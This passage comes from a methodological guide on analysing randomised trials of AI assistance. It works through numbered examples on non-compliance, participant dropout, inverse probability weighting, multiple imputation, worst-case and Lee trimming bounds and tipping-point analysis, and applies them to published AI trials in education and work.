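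The same guidelines suggest checking the weights with an outcome that the treatment can't affect. In an uplift trial, this could be a short task that everyone does without AI on the first day. If the weighted arms differ on it by more than chance would explain, the weights have failed to remove some difference between them. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, used that trial's placebo arm in a similar way. Taking a placebo shouldn't prolong life, so a good adjustment should remove the survival gap between people who took it regularly and people who didn't. They argue that the gap shows the need for better adjustment, not that adjustment is impossible.

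### Principal stratification

Compliers, always-users and never-users are examples of what the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin called principal strata in 2002. ICH's principal stratum strategy uses groups of this kind. Assignment can't move anyone from one stratum to another, so comparing the arms within a stratum compares the same kind of people. A per-protocol comparison has a different mixture of strata in each arm, so it compares different kinds of people.

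The CACE formula separates the mixtures by assuming that assignment has no effect on always-users and never-users. If disappointment or enthusiasm makes that doubtful, an alternative is to assume principal ignorability, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, always-users and compliers would do equally well in the AI arm, and never-users and compliers would do equally well in the control arm. *In defense of MAR over latent ignorability (or latent MAR)* (2024) explains that the compliers' effect is then the per-protocol comparison among people with the same measured characteristics, averaged over the kinds of people who comply. In the example, the effect is 16.7 points for both skilled people (80% − 63.3%) and unskilled people (46.7% − 30%).

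The two assumptions can be checked against each other. Under principal ignorability, the analyst can estimate the effect of assignment on always-users, which the CACE formula assumes is zero. Here the estimate is zero, because skilled users solved the task 80% of the time in both arms. An estimate clearly different from zero would mean that at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but wouldn't show which.

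Principal ignorability can't generally be tested on its own, as *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) notes, so the analyst should show how much the result depends on it. Suppose that with AI, always-users do k points better than equally skilled compliers, and that without AI, never-users do k points worse than equally skilled compliers. Always-users make up 40% of the skilled people and never-users 40% of the unskilled, so the estimate falls to 16.7 − 0.4k. An unmeasured gap of 10 points would reduce it to 12.7, and a gap of about 42 would reduce it to zero.

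### The case for excluding people anyway

Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed monitoring controls and removing those who use AI, or offering an amnesty after the study and excluding the data of people who admit to using it. A safety evaluator wants to know what people can do without the model, and a control who used a chatbot provides no direct evidence of that. Exclusion is also simple to explain, and a per-protocol result can suggest that a weak overall effect came from people ignoring a useful tool.

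But an amnesty makes the result depend on who confesses. In the first version of the trial, removing all 40 controls who used AI gives a difference of 17.5 points from the full AI arm. This is close to the CACE only by luck, since the same exclusion gives 5 points when the controls who cheat are the ones who struggle with the task. If only 20 of the 40 confess, and 16 of those 20 solved the task, then 84 of the remaining 180 controls solved it and the difference is 13.3 points. The confessions are more useful for measuring the compliance gap, in an analysis that keeps everyone's results.

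*Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* (Cole, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) points out that excluding rule-breakers is strictly valid only if people break the rules at random within each arm. Exclusion does little harm when there are few rule-breakers and the report gives the results with and without them. Removing 4 of the 200 controls can't move the control arm's success rate of 50% by more than about 1 percentage point, but removing 40 could leave it anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. The number removed also has to be small compared with the number of successes. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 5 of 76 controls succeeded, so removing 4 controls could leave a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 6.9%.

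## Reweighting for participants who drop out

Participants who quit leave no results for the analyst to put back. To keep this problem separate from non-compliance, suppose all 400 programmers follow the rules of their arm. As in the audit's example, each arm has 100 novices and 100 experts, and AI raises novices' success rate from 30% to 50% but leaves experts' at 70%.

Now half of the control arm's 100 experts quit because they dislike working without AI, the same attitude that kept developers out of the experiment run by Becker and colleagues. Of the 150 remaining controls, 30 novices and 35 experts solve the task, a success rate of 43.3%. The difference between the arms grows from 10 to 16.7 percentage points, although AI helps each person as much as before.

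### When dropout causes bias

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if dropping out is unrelated to the outcome and to anything that predicts it. If a power cut had sent home 50 controls regardless of skill, the other 150 would still have succeeded 50% of the time on average. The only effect would be a rise in the standard error from 4.95 points to 5.35.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if the people who dropped out would have had the same outcomes as those with the same measured characteristics who stayed. Despite the name, dropping out can still depend heavily on those characteristics. Here, only experts quit. If the 50 experts who quit would have done as well as the 50 who stayed, knowing who is an expert is enough to correct the estimate. If they would have done better or worse, the outcomes are *missing not at random*, and no correction based on expertise alone will work.

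Even when dropout is the same in both arms, the result may hold only for people like those who stayed, as in the Progresa evaluation. If half the experts quit each arm, the difference is 13.3 points, which is right for those who stayed but too high for everyone randomised. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 64% of the AI arm and 66% of the controls finished, and the finishers' baseline characteristics matched across arms. These similarities support the comparison among finishers but are weaker evidence about the third of participants who left.

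Participants who stay are often the stronger ones. In *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, 45.8% of a "self-search" arm returned for a second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other arms. The self-search participants who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, compared with 73.2% for their whole arm. Their later scores suggested an improvement over ten days when compared with the whole arm's earlier scores, but showed no significant change from their own earlier scores.

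### Weighting those who stayed

Inverse probability weighting works the same way for dropout as for rule-breaking. The analyst weights each person who stayed by 1 divided by their estimated chance of staying. The table shows this calculation for the control arm.

| Controls | Assigned | Stayed | Chance of staying | Weight | Solved | Solved, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1 | 30 | 30 |
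| Experts | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | | | 65 | 100 |

The weighted success rate is 100 in 200, or 50%, and the difference between the arms returns to 10 points. In symbols, with R equal to 1 for people who stayed and 0 for the rest, and ŝ the estimated chance of staying, the control arm's rate is

$$\hat\mu_0=\frac{\sum_i R_iY_i/\hat s_i}{\sum_i R_i/\hat s_i}$$

With several covariates, analysts usually use logistic regression to estimate each participant's chance of staying from characteristics measured at the start. The best characteristics to include predict both leaving and the outcome. A characteristic that predicts only leaving makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

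The analyst should fit this model separately in each arm. In the audit's example, the AI arm lost 40 experts and the control arm lost 40 novices, which shrank the apparent effect from 10 points to 2.5. Overall, 80% of people stayed in each arm and at each level of expertise. A single model with one term for arm and one for expertise would predict an 80% chance of staying for everybody, so everybody would get the same weight and the estimate would remain 2.5. Separate models give weights of 1.67 to the AI arm's experts and the control arm's novices, which brings the estimate back to 10. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a trial of chatbots and political attitudes, used a single model with terms for arm, age, gender, recruitment cohort and two baseline attitudes. As described, that model would not account for dropout that follows opposite patterns in the two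 arms.

Blank answers in the baseline survey also complicate reweighting, because a participant's chance of staying can't be predicted without a pretest score. In *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology*, a study of children, about 30% of the data on mothers' mental health were missing. Weights estimated only from the complete records gave biased results, so the researchers had to fill in the missing data before estimating the weights.

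Once the weights exist, the analyst can check several things before looking at any outcome. The control arm's weights should add up to about the 200 people assigned to it. The weighted stayers should also resemble everyone assigned to that arm, not just the stayers in the other one. Experts make up 33% of the remaining controls before weighting and 50% after, which matches the lottery. Finally, the effective sample size shows what the weights cost in precision:

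$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{100\times 1^2+50\times 2^2}=133$$

The 150 remaining controls give about as much information as 133 equally weighted people would.

The standard error has to reflect this. Software that treats a weight of 2 as two real people will report 4.95 points, as if nobody had quit. A robust standard error that treats the weights as fixed gives 5.55. Accounting for the fact that the weights were estimated lowers it slightly, to 5.45, because estimated weights always restore experts to the share the lottery gave them, whether 45 or 55 of them happen to stay, which removes a little chance variation. The bootstrap accounts for the estimation automatically if the analyst refits the staying model in every resample.

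The 95% interval is then −0.7 to 20.7 points, which includes zero. Before the correction, the difference was 16.7 points, more than three standard errors from zero.

### Extreme weights

Suppose only 4 of the 100 control experts stay. Each gets a weight of 25, and the control arm, with 104 people remaining, has an effective sample size of about 15. One expert's success or failure changes the arm's weighted success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

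Analysts often trim such weights by capping them. With a cap of 10, the 4 experts count as 40 people instead of 100. If experts solve the task 70% of the time, the estimated effect averages 18.6 points, compared with 28.5 without weights and 10 with the full weights. Trimming makes the estimate steadier but brings back part of the bias, so the report should give results for more than one cap.

Stabilising the weights makes them easier to inspect. The analyst replaces the 1 in the numerator with the overall share who stayed, here 75%, so the weights become 0.75 and 1.5 and average 1. This doesn't change a simple comparison of success rates, because experts still count twice as much as novices. *Perceived Suitability for Being a Dental Hygienist and Self‐Compassion*, which followed up 73% of its students, reports stabilised weights with a mean of 1.02, a standard deviation of 0.16 and a range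 from 0.79 to 1.85. Weights like these reduce the effective sample by only about 2%, and the researchers saw no need to trim them.

Stabilisation can also improve precision in longer trials. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* describes numerators that depend on time and baseline covariates. Any covariate in the numerator must also be in the outcome model, because the weights no longer remove the imbalance in that covariate. When dropout is spread over several weeks, the analyst can multiply together each participant's weekly chances of staying, as with the weekly breaches of the AI ban. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* applies this method to patients who stop returning questionnaires, assuming that nobody who leaves comes back.

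Reweighting requires every kind of participant to have some chance of staying in the trial, an assumption called positivity. If all 100 control experts had quit, a regression on years of experience might still produce weights, but the most experienced novices would be standing in for the experts. The analyst could instead estimate the effect only for novices, for whom it is 20 points, and state that the trial provides no evidence on experts.

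### Modelling the outcome as well

Weighting works only if the model of who stays is correct. An analyst could instead model the outcome and use standardisation, as for chance imbalance. Among the remaining controls, 30% of novices and 70% of experts succeed. Averaged over the arm's original members, these rates give 50%, so the effect is again 10 points.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. It starts with each person's predicted outcome, then uses the weighted prediction errors of the people who stayed to correct the average:

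$$\hat\mu_0=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\hat m(x_i)+\frac{R_i}{\hat s_i}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here m̂ is the predicted chance of success for a control with characteristics x, and n is the number of people assigned to the control arm. The next table shows the results when one or both models ignore expertise. The wrong outcome model predicts a 43.3% chance of success for every control, and the wrong staying model gives everyone a 75% chance of staying.

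| Outcome model | Staying model | Average prediction | Correction | Control rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 50% | 0 | 50% | 10 points |
| Wrong | Right | 43.3% | +6.7 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.3% | 0 | 43.3% | 16.7 points |

In the second row, the prediction is too high for novices and too low for experts. The remaining experts' errors count double, which raises the average by the right amount, so one correct model is enough. But this protects only against mistakes in how the analyst used the measured data. If the leavers differ from similar stayers in some unmeasured way, the estimate will still be wrong, even if both models are as good as the data allow.

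### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in the missing results instead of reweighting the observed ones. As *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* explains, the analyst draws plausible values from a model several times, analyses each completed dataset separately and combines the answers with formulas called Rubin's rules. In the example, the analyst draws a result of solved or failed for each of the 50 experts who quit, with a chance of success close to 70%. One completed dataset might contain 37 successes among these experts and another 32.

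The average estimate over many datasets is 10 points. For its variance, Rubin's rules add the ordinary variance within a dataset, W, to the variance of the estimates between the m datasets, B:

$$T=W+\Bigl(1+\frac1m\Bigr)B$$

W is 0.00245, as in the original trial. B is about 0.00053, half from randomness in the draws and half from uncertainty about the 70%, which is estimated from only 50 people. With many datasets, the standard error is 5.45 points, the same as for weighting. Filling in the missing results only once and treating them as real would give a standard error of 4.95 points.

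The two methods agree here because there is a single yes-or-no covariate. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) describes the general trade-off. Imputation is usually more precise, but it needs a model of all the missing data together, while weighting needs only a model of whether someone's data are complete. Either can cause serious bias if its model is poor and much of the data is missing. The paper also examines a hybrid that imputes isolated gaps and uses weights for larger blocks of missing data. That would suit a trial with ten tasks per person, in which some people skip a task and others leave after the first.

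Some researchers use maximum likelihood, which fits one model to all the available observations without filling in missing values. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used this method in a trial that asked people to give up AI assistants. In that trial, 85.9% of the treatment group and 74.3% of the control group completed the final survey. Maximum likelihood too assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

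When a trial has both non-compliance and dropout, correcting for one doesn't correct for the other. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* points out that standard instrumental-variable software drops people with missing outcomes, so its estimates are valid only if outcomes are missing completely at random. Imputing the missing outcomes first, or weighting the instrumental-variable regression, relaxes this assumption to missing at random. The model of who stays can then include whether each person used the treatment, which may well predict dropout.

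### If the better experts leave

Now suppose the control experts who quit were the better ones. Of the 50 who left, 45 would have solved the task, while only 25 of the 50 who stayed did. 70% of the 100 experts would still have succeeded without AI, so the true average effect is still 10 points.

The remaining controls solve 55 of 150 tasks (36.7%), and the raw difference is 23.3 points. Weighting the remaining experts by 2 gives 80 of 200, or 40%, and an effect of 20 points. The correction removes only a quarter of the error. Every check still passes, because the weights add up to 200, experts make up half of the weighted arm and the effective sample is 133, as before.

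A better check on the same data would not help. A second trial could have identical data even though only 25 of the 50 experts who quit would have succeeded. Outcomes in that trial would be missing at random, and its true effect would be 20 points. Any test would give the same answer for both trials. The analyst can see that experts solve the task 70% of the time with AI and 50% without, but not whether this is because AI helps experts or because the best ones left the control arm.

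A pretest before randomization that separated the strong experts from the weak ones might have shown that no strong expert stayed in the control arm. Weighting would then have been impossible, but the analyst would have known why. Exit interviews or results from a few of the dropouts could also show whether the people who left were unusually able.

Otherwise, the analyst can vary the assumption. If the experts who quit would have succeeded δ percentage points more often than those who stayed, the estimated effect is 20 − 0.25δ, because they are a quarter of the control arm. A gap of 40 points, as here, brings it down to 10. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) does the same with multiple imputation. It reanalyses a trial of belief change in which 325 of 375 participants remained after two months, and adds a fixed amount to the imputed values in one arm at a time. Readers then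 have to judge which shifts are plausible. (Bounds go further by considering every result the leavers could have had.)

### What reweighting changed in AI trials

The clearest recent case is a World Bank trial in Nigeria. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot and reported a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the final test. A lottery assigned 657 students to the AI group and 671 to the control group, but only 422 and 337 of them took that test, so 36% of the AI group and 50% of the control group dropped out. The researchers modelled the chance of taking the test from students' observed characteristics and reweighted the results accordingly. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

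| Outcome | Unweighted | Weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.310 (0.068) | 0.272 (0.067) | −12% |
| English | 0.238 (0.068) | 0.194 (0.068) | −18% |
| Digital skills | 0.139 (0.076) | 0.102 (0.075) | −27% |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.309 (0.077) | 0.301 (0.074) | −3% |
| School's own English exam | 0.206 (0.067) | 0.134 (0.059) | −35% |

The paper describes the estimates as largely unchanged, which is fair for the total score but less so for the school's own exam, where the effect fell by a third. That exam covered the whole term's material, so it is arguably the better test of whether students learned English beyond what the sessions taught. All five estimates fell, possibly because weaker students left more often, since the paper also finds that students with lower earlier exam scores gained less from the programme.

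The weights can't account for motivation, which probably affected who turned up for a test after six weeks. If only the most motivated students in the control group came, the estimates are too low even after weighting. The main regressions also include only 654 of the 759 students who took the test, presumably because an earlier exam score was required, so they cover about half of the students randomised. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper's code for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure, but their check doesn't show whether the missing students biased the results.

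Dropout was far worse in a trial with 2,440 Flemish secondary students. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) compared ordinary lessons on income tax with a generic chatbot and one tailored to the curriculum. The lessons were finished by 19.3% of the controls, 23.8% of the generic chatbot's users and 33.5% of the tailored chatbot's users. After imputing the missing scores, the paper gives the tailored chatbot's effect as 0.06 standard deviations in the abstract and 0.036 in the introduction. It also says the generic chatbot lowered completion by 5 points, which doesn't fit the completion rates. Even without these discrepancies, three quarters of the students lacked complete test data, so the full-sample result depends mostly on the imputation model.

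In other trials, reweighting made almost no difference. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a four-arm trial of AI-assisted writing, lost 14.1% of its students, and neither weighting nor multiple imputation moved any estimate by more than 0.08 points on its scale. Weighting could hardly have changed the result, because dropout was unrelated to the arm or to any baseline measure, which makes the weights nearly equal. In the trial of chatbots and political attitudes, 924 of 1,104 people returned after a week, and they differed clearly from the others only in age. Weighting left the estimate essentially unchanged. That rules out distortion by the measured characteristics, but the paper's conclusion that selective dropout was not hiding an effect goes further.

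Some trials with uneven dropout use neither method. The trial in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) lost 27.7% of the students assigned to an AI science tutor and 33.2% of the controls, and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among the rest. Its regression includes the pretest score, so it already adjusts for dropout related to that score if the score's relationship with later results is roughly linear and the tutor helps weak and strong students about equally. Weighting on the pretest alone would probably add little. Learning more would require another measurement from before random assignment that predicts who leaves, such as attendance or how much students revise on their own.

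## Bounds for dropout that measured data cannot explain

When the better experts in the control group quit, reweighting put the effect at 20 points although the true effect was 10, and no check on the data could reveal the error. An analyst who doubts that measured characteristics explain who left can instead calculate the range of effects across all possible values of the missing results, though this range can be wide.

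### Worst-case bounds

In one version of the trial, 50 of the 200 controls quit, all of them experts, and nobody left the AI arm. Of the remaining 150 controls, 65 solved the task, compared with 120 of the 200 people in the AI arm (60%). If none of the 50 would have solved it, the control rate is 65 in 200, or 32.5%, and the effect is 27.5 points. If all 50 would have solved it, the rate is 115 in 200, or 57.5%, and the effect is 2.5 points. The estimated average effect on all 400 people is therefore between 2.5 and 27.5 points, whatever made the 50 leave.

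In general, let m be the share of an arm with missing outcomes, Ȳ the average among those who stayed, and L and U the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The lower bound is

$$(1-m_1)\bar Y_1+m_1L-\bigl[(1-m_0)\bar Y_0+m_0U\bigr]$$

and the upper bound swaps L and U. For a task that people either solve or fail, the width of the range in percentage points is simply the two arms' dropout percentages added together, here 0 + 25.

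Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, trace such bounds to 1950 and credit the economist Charles Manski with making them popular. The bounds also work where reweighting failed. When the better experts left, the remaining controls solved only 55 tasks, which gives bounds of 7.5 and 32.5 points. The true effect of 10 points lies between them.

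The bounds are also subject to chance, and in the first version each has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that when the range is wide, a 95% interval for the effect needs to extend only about 1.64 standard errors beyond each end, because the true effect can't be near both ends at once. Here that interval runs from −5.6 to 35.4 points. Recruiting more people would shrink the margins added for chance, but the 25 points between the bounds would remain unless fewer people dropped out.

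### Lee's trimming bounds

Worst-case bounds require an outcome with a known minimum and maximum, which rules out measures such as completion time. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2009) developed an alternative for a study of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme's effect on hourly wages is hard to measure because only people with jobs have a wage. Lee's method estimates the effect on people whose outcome researchers would observe whichever arm they were in.

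Lee's method assumes that assignment can affect whether people stay in only one direction. Lee calls this monotonicity, the same name Imbens and Angrist gave to the assumption that there are no defiers. In the invented trial, it means that anyone who would stay as a control would also stay in the AI arm. The 150 remaining controls are therefore all people who would stay in either arm, so their success rate of 43.3% needs no correction.

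The AI arm is a mixture of people who would stay in either arm and people who would have quit as controls. If s is the share of an arm that stayed, the second group makes up a share

$$p=\frac{s_1-s_0}{s_1}=\frac{1-0.75}{1}=0.25$$

of the AI arm's finishers, or 50 of the 200. Nobody knows which 50, so the analyst tries both extremes. Removing 50 people who solved the task leaves 70 successes among 150 people (46.7%), and an effect of 3.3 points. Removing 50 who failed leaves 120 successes (80%), and an effect of 36.7 points. (If the control arm had kept more people, the analyst would trim that arm instead.)

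This range of 3.3 to 36.7 points applies only to people who would stay in the trial whichever arm they were assigned to. Two thirds of them are novices, who gain 20 points, and the rest are experts, who gain nothing, so their true average effect is 13.3 points.

Lee's bounds are wider than the worst-case bounds here, despite the extra assumption, because the two ranges describe different people. Both calculations leave 50 successes in doubt. The worst-case bounds divide them by the 200 people in an arm, which gives a range 25 points wide, while Lee's bounds divide them by the 150 who would stay, which gives 33.3.

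Lee's method gives a much narrower range than worst-case bounds when both arms lose many people at similar rates, because the width of its range depends on the difference between the dropout rates, while the width of the worst-case range depends on their sum. If 25% of the AI arm and 30% of the controls had left, the worst-case range would be 55 points wide and Lee's about 7. In the Job Corps trial, 61% of the treatment group and 57% of the controls had a wage to report four years after random assignment. Lee trimmed 6.8% of the treatment group's wages and estimated that the effect on wages was between about −2% and 9%. Worst-case bounds on the same data ran from roughly −75% to 80%.

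Covariates can narrow the range. No control novices dropped out, so no AI-arm novices need trimming, and the effect for novices is exactly 20 points. Among experts, 50 of the AI arm's 100 must be trimmed. Depending on which 50 are removed, the success rate of the rest lies between 40% and 100%. The remaining control experts have a success rate of 70%, so the effect for experts lies between −30 and 30 points. Lee weights the groups by their shares of the remaining controls, two thirds for novices and one third for experts, which gives a combined range of 3.3 to 23.3 points.

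Only the upper bound changed. The earlier one came from removing 50 people who failed, but only 30 of the AI arm's experts failed, so at least 20 of those removed must have been novices, and novices don't quit. The same method doesn't change the worst-case bounds, because they already fill in results only for the people who left.

### When people leave for opposite reasons

Monotonicity is safe in this example because nobody left the AI arm, so there is no sign that access drives anyone out. In real AI trials, some people may leave because they dislike working without AI and others because they dislike using it. A trial that recruits both kinds of people breaks the monotonicity that Lee's bounds assume. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared learning with ChatGPT to learning with Google, and more people dropped out of the ChatGPT arm. The difference was not statistically significant, but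 it fits the study's finding that ChatGPT users had worse experiences and a higher mental load.

In the audit's example, the AI arm lost 40 experts and the control arm lost 40 novices, so equal shares stayed. Lee's formula therefore trims nobody and gives a single figure of 2.5 points, although the true effect is 10. Lee suggests checking for this by comparing the finishers' characteristics across arms. That comparison reveals the problem here, as it did in the audit, but would not have if the two groups of leavers had differed only in something nobody measured.

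Zhang and Rubin proposed one remedy in 2003 that does not assume monotonicity. Since 20% of the AI arm left, up to 20% of all participants might be people who would stay only as controls. By the same argument, up to 20% might stay only with AI. The analyst therefore trims 40 of the 160 finishers from each arm, in whichever direction gives the worst case. The method works only if the shares who stayed in the two arms add up to more than 100%.

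Another remedy, *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020), lets the direction of AI's effect on dropout vary with covariates. It would trim the AI arm among novices and the control arm among experts. The next table compares the methods, in percentage points.

| Method | Whom it describes | Only control experts quit | AI-arm experts and control novices quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Everyone randomised | 2.5 to 27.5 | −18 to 22 |
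| Lee's bounds | People who would stay in either arm | 3.3 to 36.7 | 2.5 |
| Trimming within novices and experts | People who would stay in either arm | 3.3 to 23.3 | −21.7 to 36.7 |
| Trimming without monotonicity | People who would stay in either arm | 3.3 to 36.7 | −30 to 36.7 |
| *True effect* | Everyone randomised | 10 | 10 |
| *True effect* | People who would stay in either arm | 13.3 | 10 |

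In the last column, every valid range includes zero, and the only precise answer is wrong.

Better covariates would narrow the range. Semenova shows that, under simplifying assumptions, its width is proportional to the variation in outcomes that the covariates leave unexplained, which is another reason to give a pretest. Semenova also found that monotonicity fails for Job Corps participants as a whole. Letting the direction vary with covariates gave an effect on wages of 4.0% to 4.6% at week 90. This result still assumes that everyone with the same covariates reacts in the same direction, which the data can't confirm. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) relaxes this assumption by allowing a limited share of people to react in the opposite direction, and *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* uses machine learning to draw on many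 covariates at once.

### Trimming in AI trials

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used Lee's bounds twice in one experiment, with very different results. The participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. In the first task, treatment pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it together, while control pairs worked as they liked. In the treatment arm, 26.8% of pairs failed to produce a document, compared with 4.1% in the control arm. The treatment pairs' documents scored 4.96 points lower on a 22-point scale. The bounds on this effect were −7.01 and −3.34, both below zero, so selective dropout alone can't explain the drop in quality.

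In a second task, which people did alone after different kinds of training, 36.6% of controls and 55.2% of the treatment arm handed in nothing. Of the documents handed in, 61.8% from controls and 77.0% from the treatment arm got perfect scores, an apparent gain of 15 points. Trimming 36 of the 123 control documents gave a range for the gain of −10 to 31 points.

Monotonicity is also easier to believe for the first task. Only 4 of 97 control pairs failed to finish, so very few pairs can have needed the procedure to finish. In the second task, more than a third of controls handed in nothing, so the treatment could have led some people to finish and others to give up. Lee's bounds deal only with missing documents. Trimming can't remove an effect of the time of day, and the control arm worked in the morning while the treatment arm worked in the afternoon.

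Lee's method also applies when researchers exclude people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let one arm practise fractions with an AI assistant and then tested both arms without it. In their first experiment, they removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. The AI could supply the practice answers, so the exclusions left 185 of 191 people in the AI arm but only 120 of 163 in the control arm. The AI arm then solved 57% of the test problems, and the control arm solved 74%.

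Monotonicity is plausible here, because someone who could pass the practice stage alone could also pass it with AI. Lee's formula therefore calls for trimming the lowest-scoring 24% of the AI arm. The published means and standard deviations suggest that this would raise the arm's solve rate to roughly 74%, the same as the controls', so the exclusions could account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their second experiment based exclusions on a pretest without AI. These exclusions removed 11.7% of the AI arm and 12.9% of the controls, and the gap was 6 points, still statistically significant.

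When few participants drop out, the bounds mostly confirm the main result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lost 3.5% to 5.0% of participants in each of four studies, unevenly across arms in two of them, and the bounds on its main comparisons stayed above zero. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people left the arm in which an AI argued against the theory, compared with 3 and 0 in the other arms. The main analysis assumed that the beliefs of those who left would not have changed. This understates the AI's effect if the AI would have persuaded them and overstates it if the AI's arguments would have strengthened their belief in the theory. Lee's bounds do not need this assumption, and they excluded zero for every comparison that was significant in the main analysis.

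### Tipping points

A range includes every possible result for the leavers, however unlikely, even one in which all 50 experts would have failed a task that most experts solve. Tipping-point analysis calculates how unusual the leavers would have to be to change the conclusion, and readers then judge whether that is plausible.

If k of the 50 missing controls would have solved the task, the effect is 27.5 − k/2 points, which is above zero even when k is 50. For the effect to fall below 5 points, more than 45 of the 50 would have to have succeeded, a rate above 90%, while the experts who stayed succeeded 70% of the time. So a claim that AI helps by at least 5 points is fairly robust to dropout. Statistical significance is less robust. A 70% success rate among the missing controls would mean 35 successes. The effect would then be 10 points, and the 95% interval would just exclude zero, but with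 36 successes it would include zero.

When both arms lose people, the analyst varies two numbers: how many tasks the missing people in each arm would have solved. In the audit's example, the finishers solved 92 tasks in the AI arm and 88 in the control arm, and 40 people are missing from each. The effect disappears if the missing controls would have solved 4 more tasks than the missing people in the AI arm. Although that is a small difference, the missing controls would probably have solved fewer tasks, because they are novices without AI and the missing people in the AI arm are experts with it.

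For this reason, *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends starting with the audit's comparison of leavers and stayers. It also reports that drug regulators increasingly ask for tipping-point analyses when they suspect that patients left for reasons related to their outcomes.

A compromise between a single guess and the worst case is to assume that only some of the leavers are unusual. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) develop bounds of this kind in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*. Suppose a share δ of the 50 leavers would either all have succeeded or all have failed, and the rest would have succeeded at the same rate as the experts who stayed. The effect then lies between 10 − 7.5δ and 10 + 17.5δ points. If δ is a half, the range is 6.3 to 18.8 points.

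### Following up some of the leavers

All these methods use only the data the trial already has. Coppock and colleagues recommend collecting more, by choosing a random sample of the participants who dropped out and spending enough money and effort to get results from most of them. Because the sample is random, it represents everyone who dropped out, including those who left for reasons nobody measured. Worst-case bounds are then needed only for the people the follow-up also fails to reach.

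Suppose the researchers pick 20 of the 50 missing controls at random and offer them a generous fee. Of these, 16 attempt the task and 12 solve it. Counting the other 4 first as failures and then as successes puts the leavers' success rate between 12 in 20 (60%) and 16 in 20 (80%). The control arm's rate is then between 47.5% and 52.5%, and the effect is between 7.5 and 12.5 points. The 16 extra results narrow the range from 25 points to 5. After allowing for chance, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 22 points. Reweighting gave almost the same interval, −0.7 to 20.7, but it required assuming that expertise explained who left.

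Coppock and colleagues tested the method in an online experiment on how news articles affect people's view of political polarisation, measured on a scale from 0 to 6. Ten days later, 536 of the 1,980 participants did not return for a second survey that paid $1. The researchers offered $4 to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 72 accepted. The worst-case bounds narrowed from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57], a range still much wider than the estimate of 0.13 from those who answered the first time.

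The method assumes that people perform the same in the follow-up as they would have in the original trial. This is harder to defend for an uplift trial than for an opinion survey. A programmer who attempts the task a month late may have practised or heard the solution from a colleague, and may work harder for the larger fee. A control participant working at home may also use a chatbot. It is best to follow up within days, under the original conditions, and to sample dropouts from both arms.

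### Which method to report

The choice depends mainly on how large the dropout is relative to the effect. If the two arms' dropout percentages add up to much less than the estimated effect, worst-case bounds are enough, and they need no assumption about why people left. With 2% missing from each arm of the invented trial, the bounds would be 4 points wide.

At moderate dropout, perhaps 5% to 20% in each arm, worst-case bounds usually include zero even when the effect is real, so a reweighted estimate with a tipping-point analysis is more useful. Lee's bounds are a good addition if people have a clear reason to leave one arm but not the other. The analyst should state that reason and whom the bounds describe. If people might leave either arm because of their assignment, trimming within groups is safer, though it gives a wider range.

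Above that level, or when the arms' dropout rates differ by 10 points or more, a single estimate shouldn't be the main result. Any remaining budget is best spent following up leavers. If it is too late for that, the report should give bounds alongside the reweighted estimate. The World Bank's Nigerian trial, for example, lost 36% of the AI group and 50% of the controls, so Lee's formula would trim 22% of the AI group's scores. If those scores were roughly bell-shaped, the reported gain of 0.31 standard deviations would become a range from about −0.07 to 0.69, although the students' earlier exam scores could probably narrow it.

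## Estimating how effects differ between people, tasks and dates

Most of the corrections so far have relied on knowing that AI raises novices' success rate by 20 points and doesn't change experts'. In a real trial, the analyst has to estimate such heterogeneous effects (effects that differ between people, tasks or dates) from the data, which usually takes far more participants than estimating the average effect.

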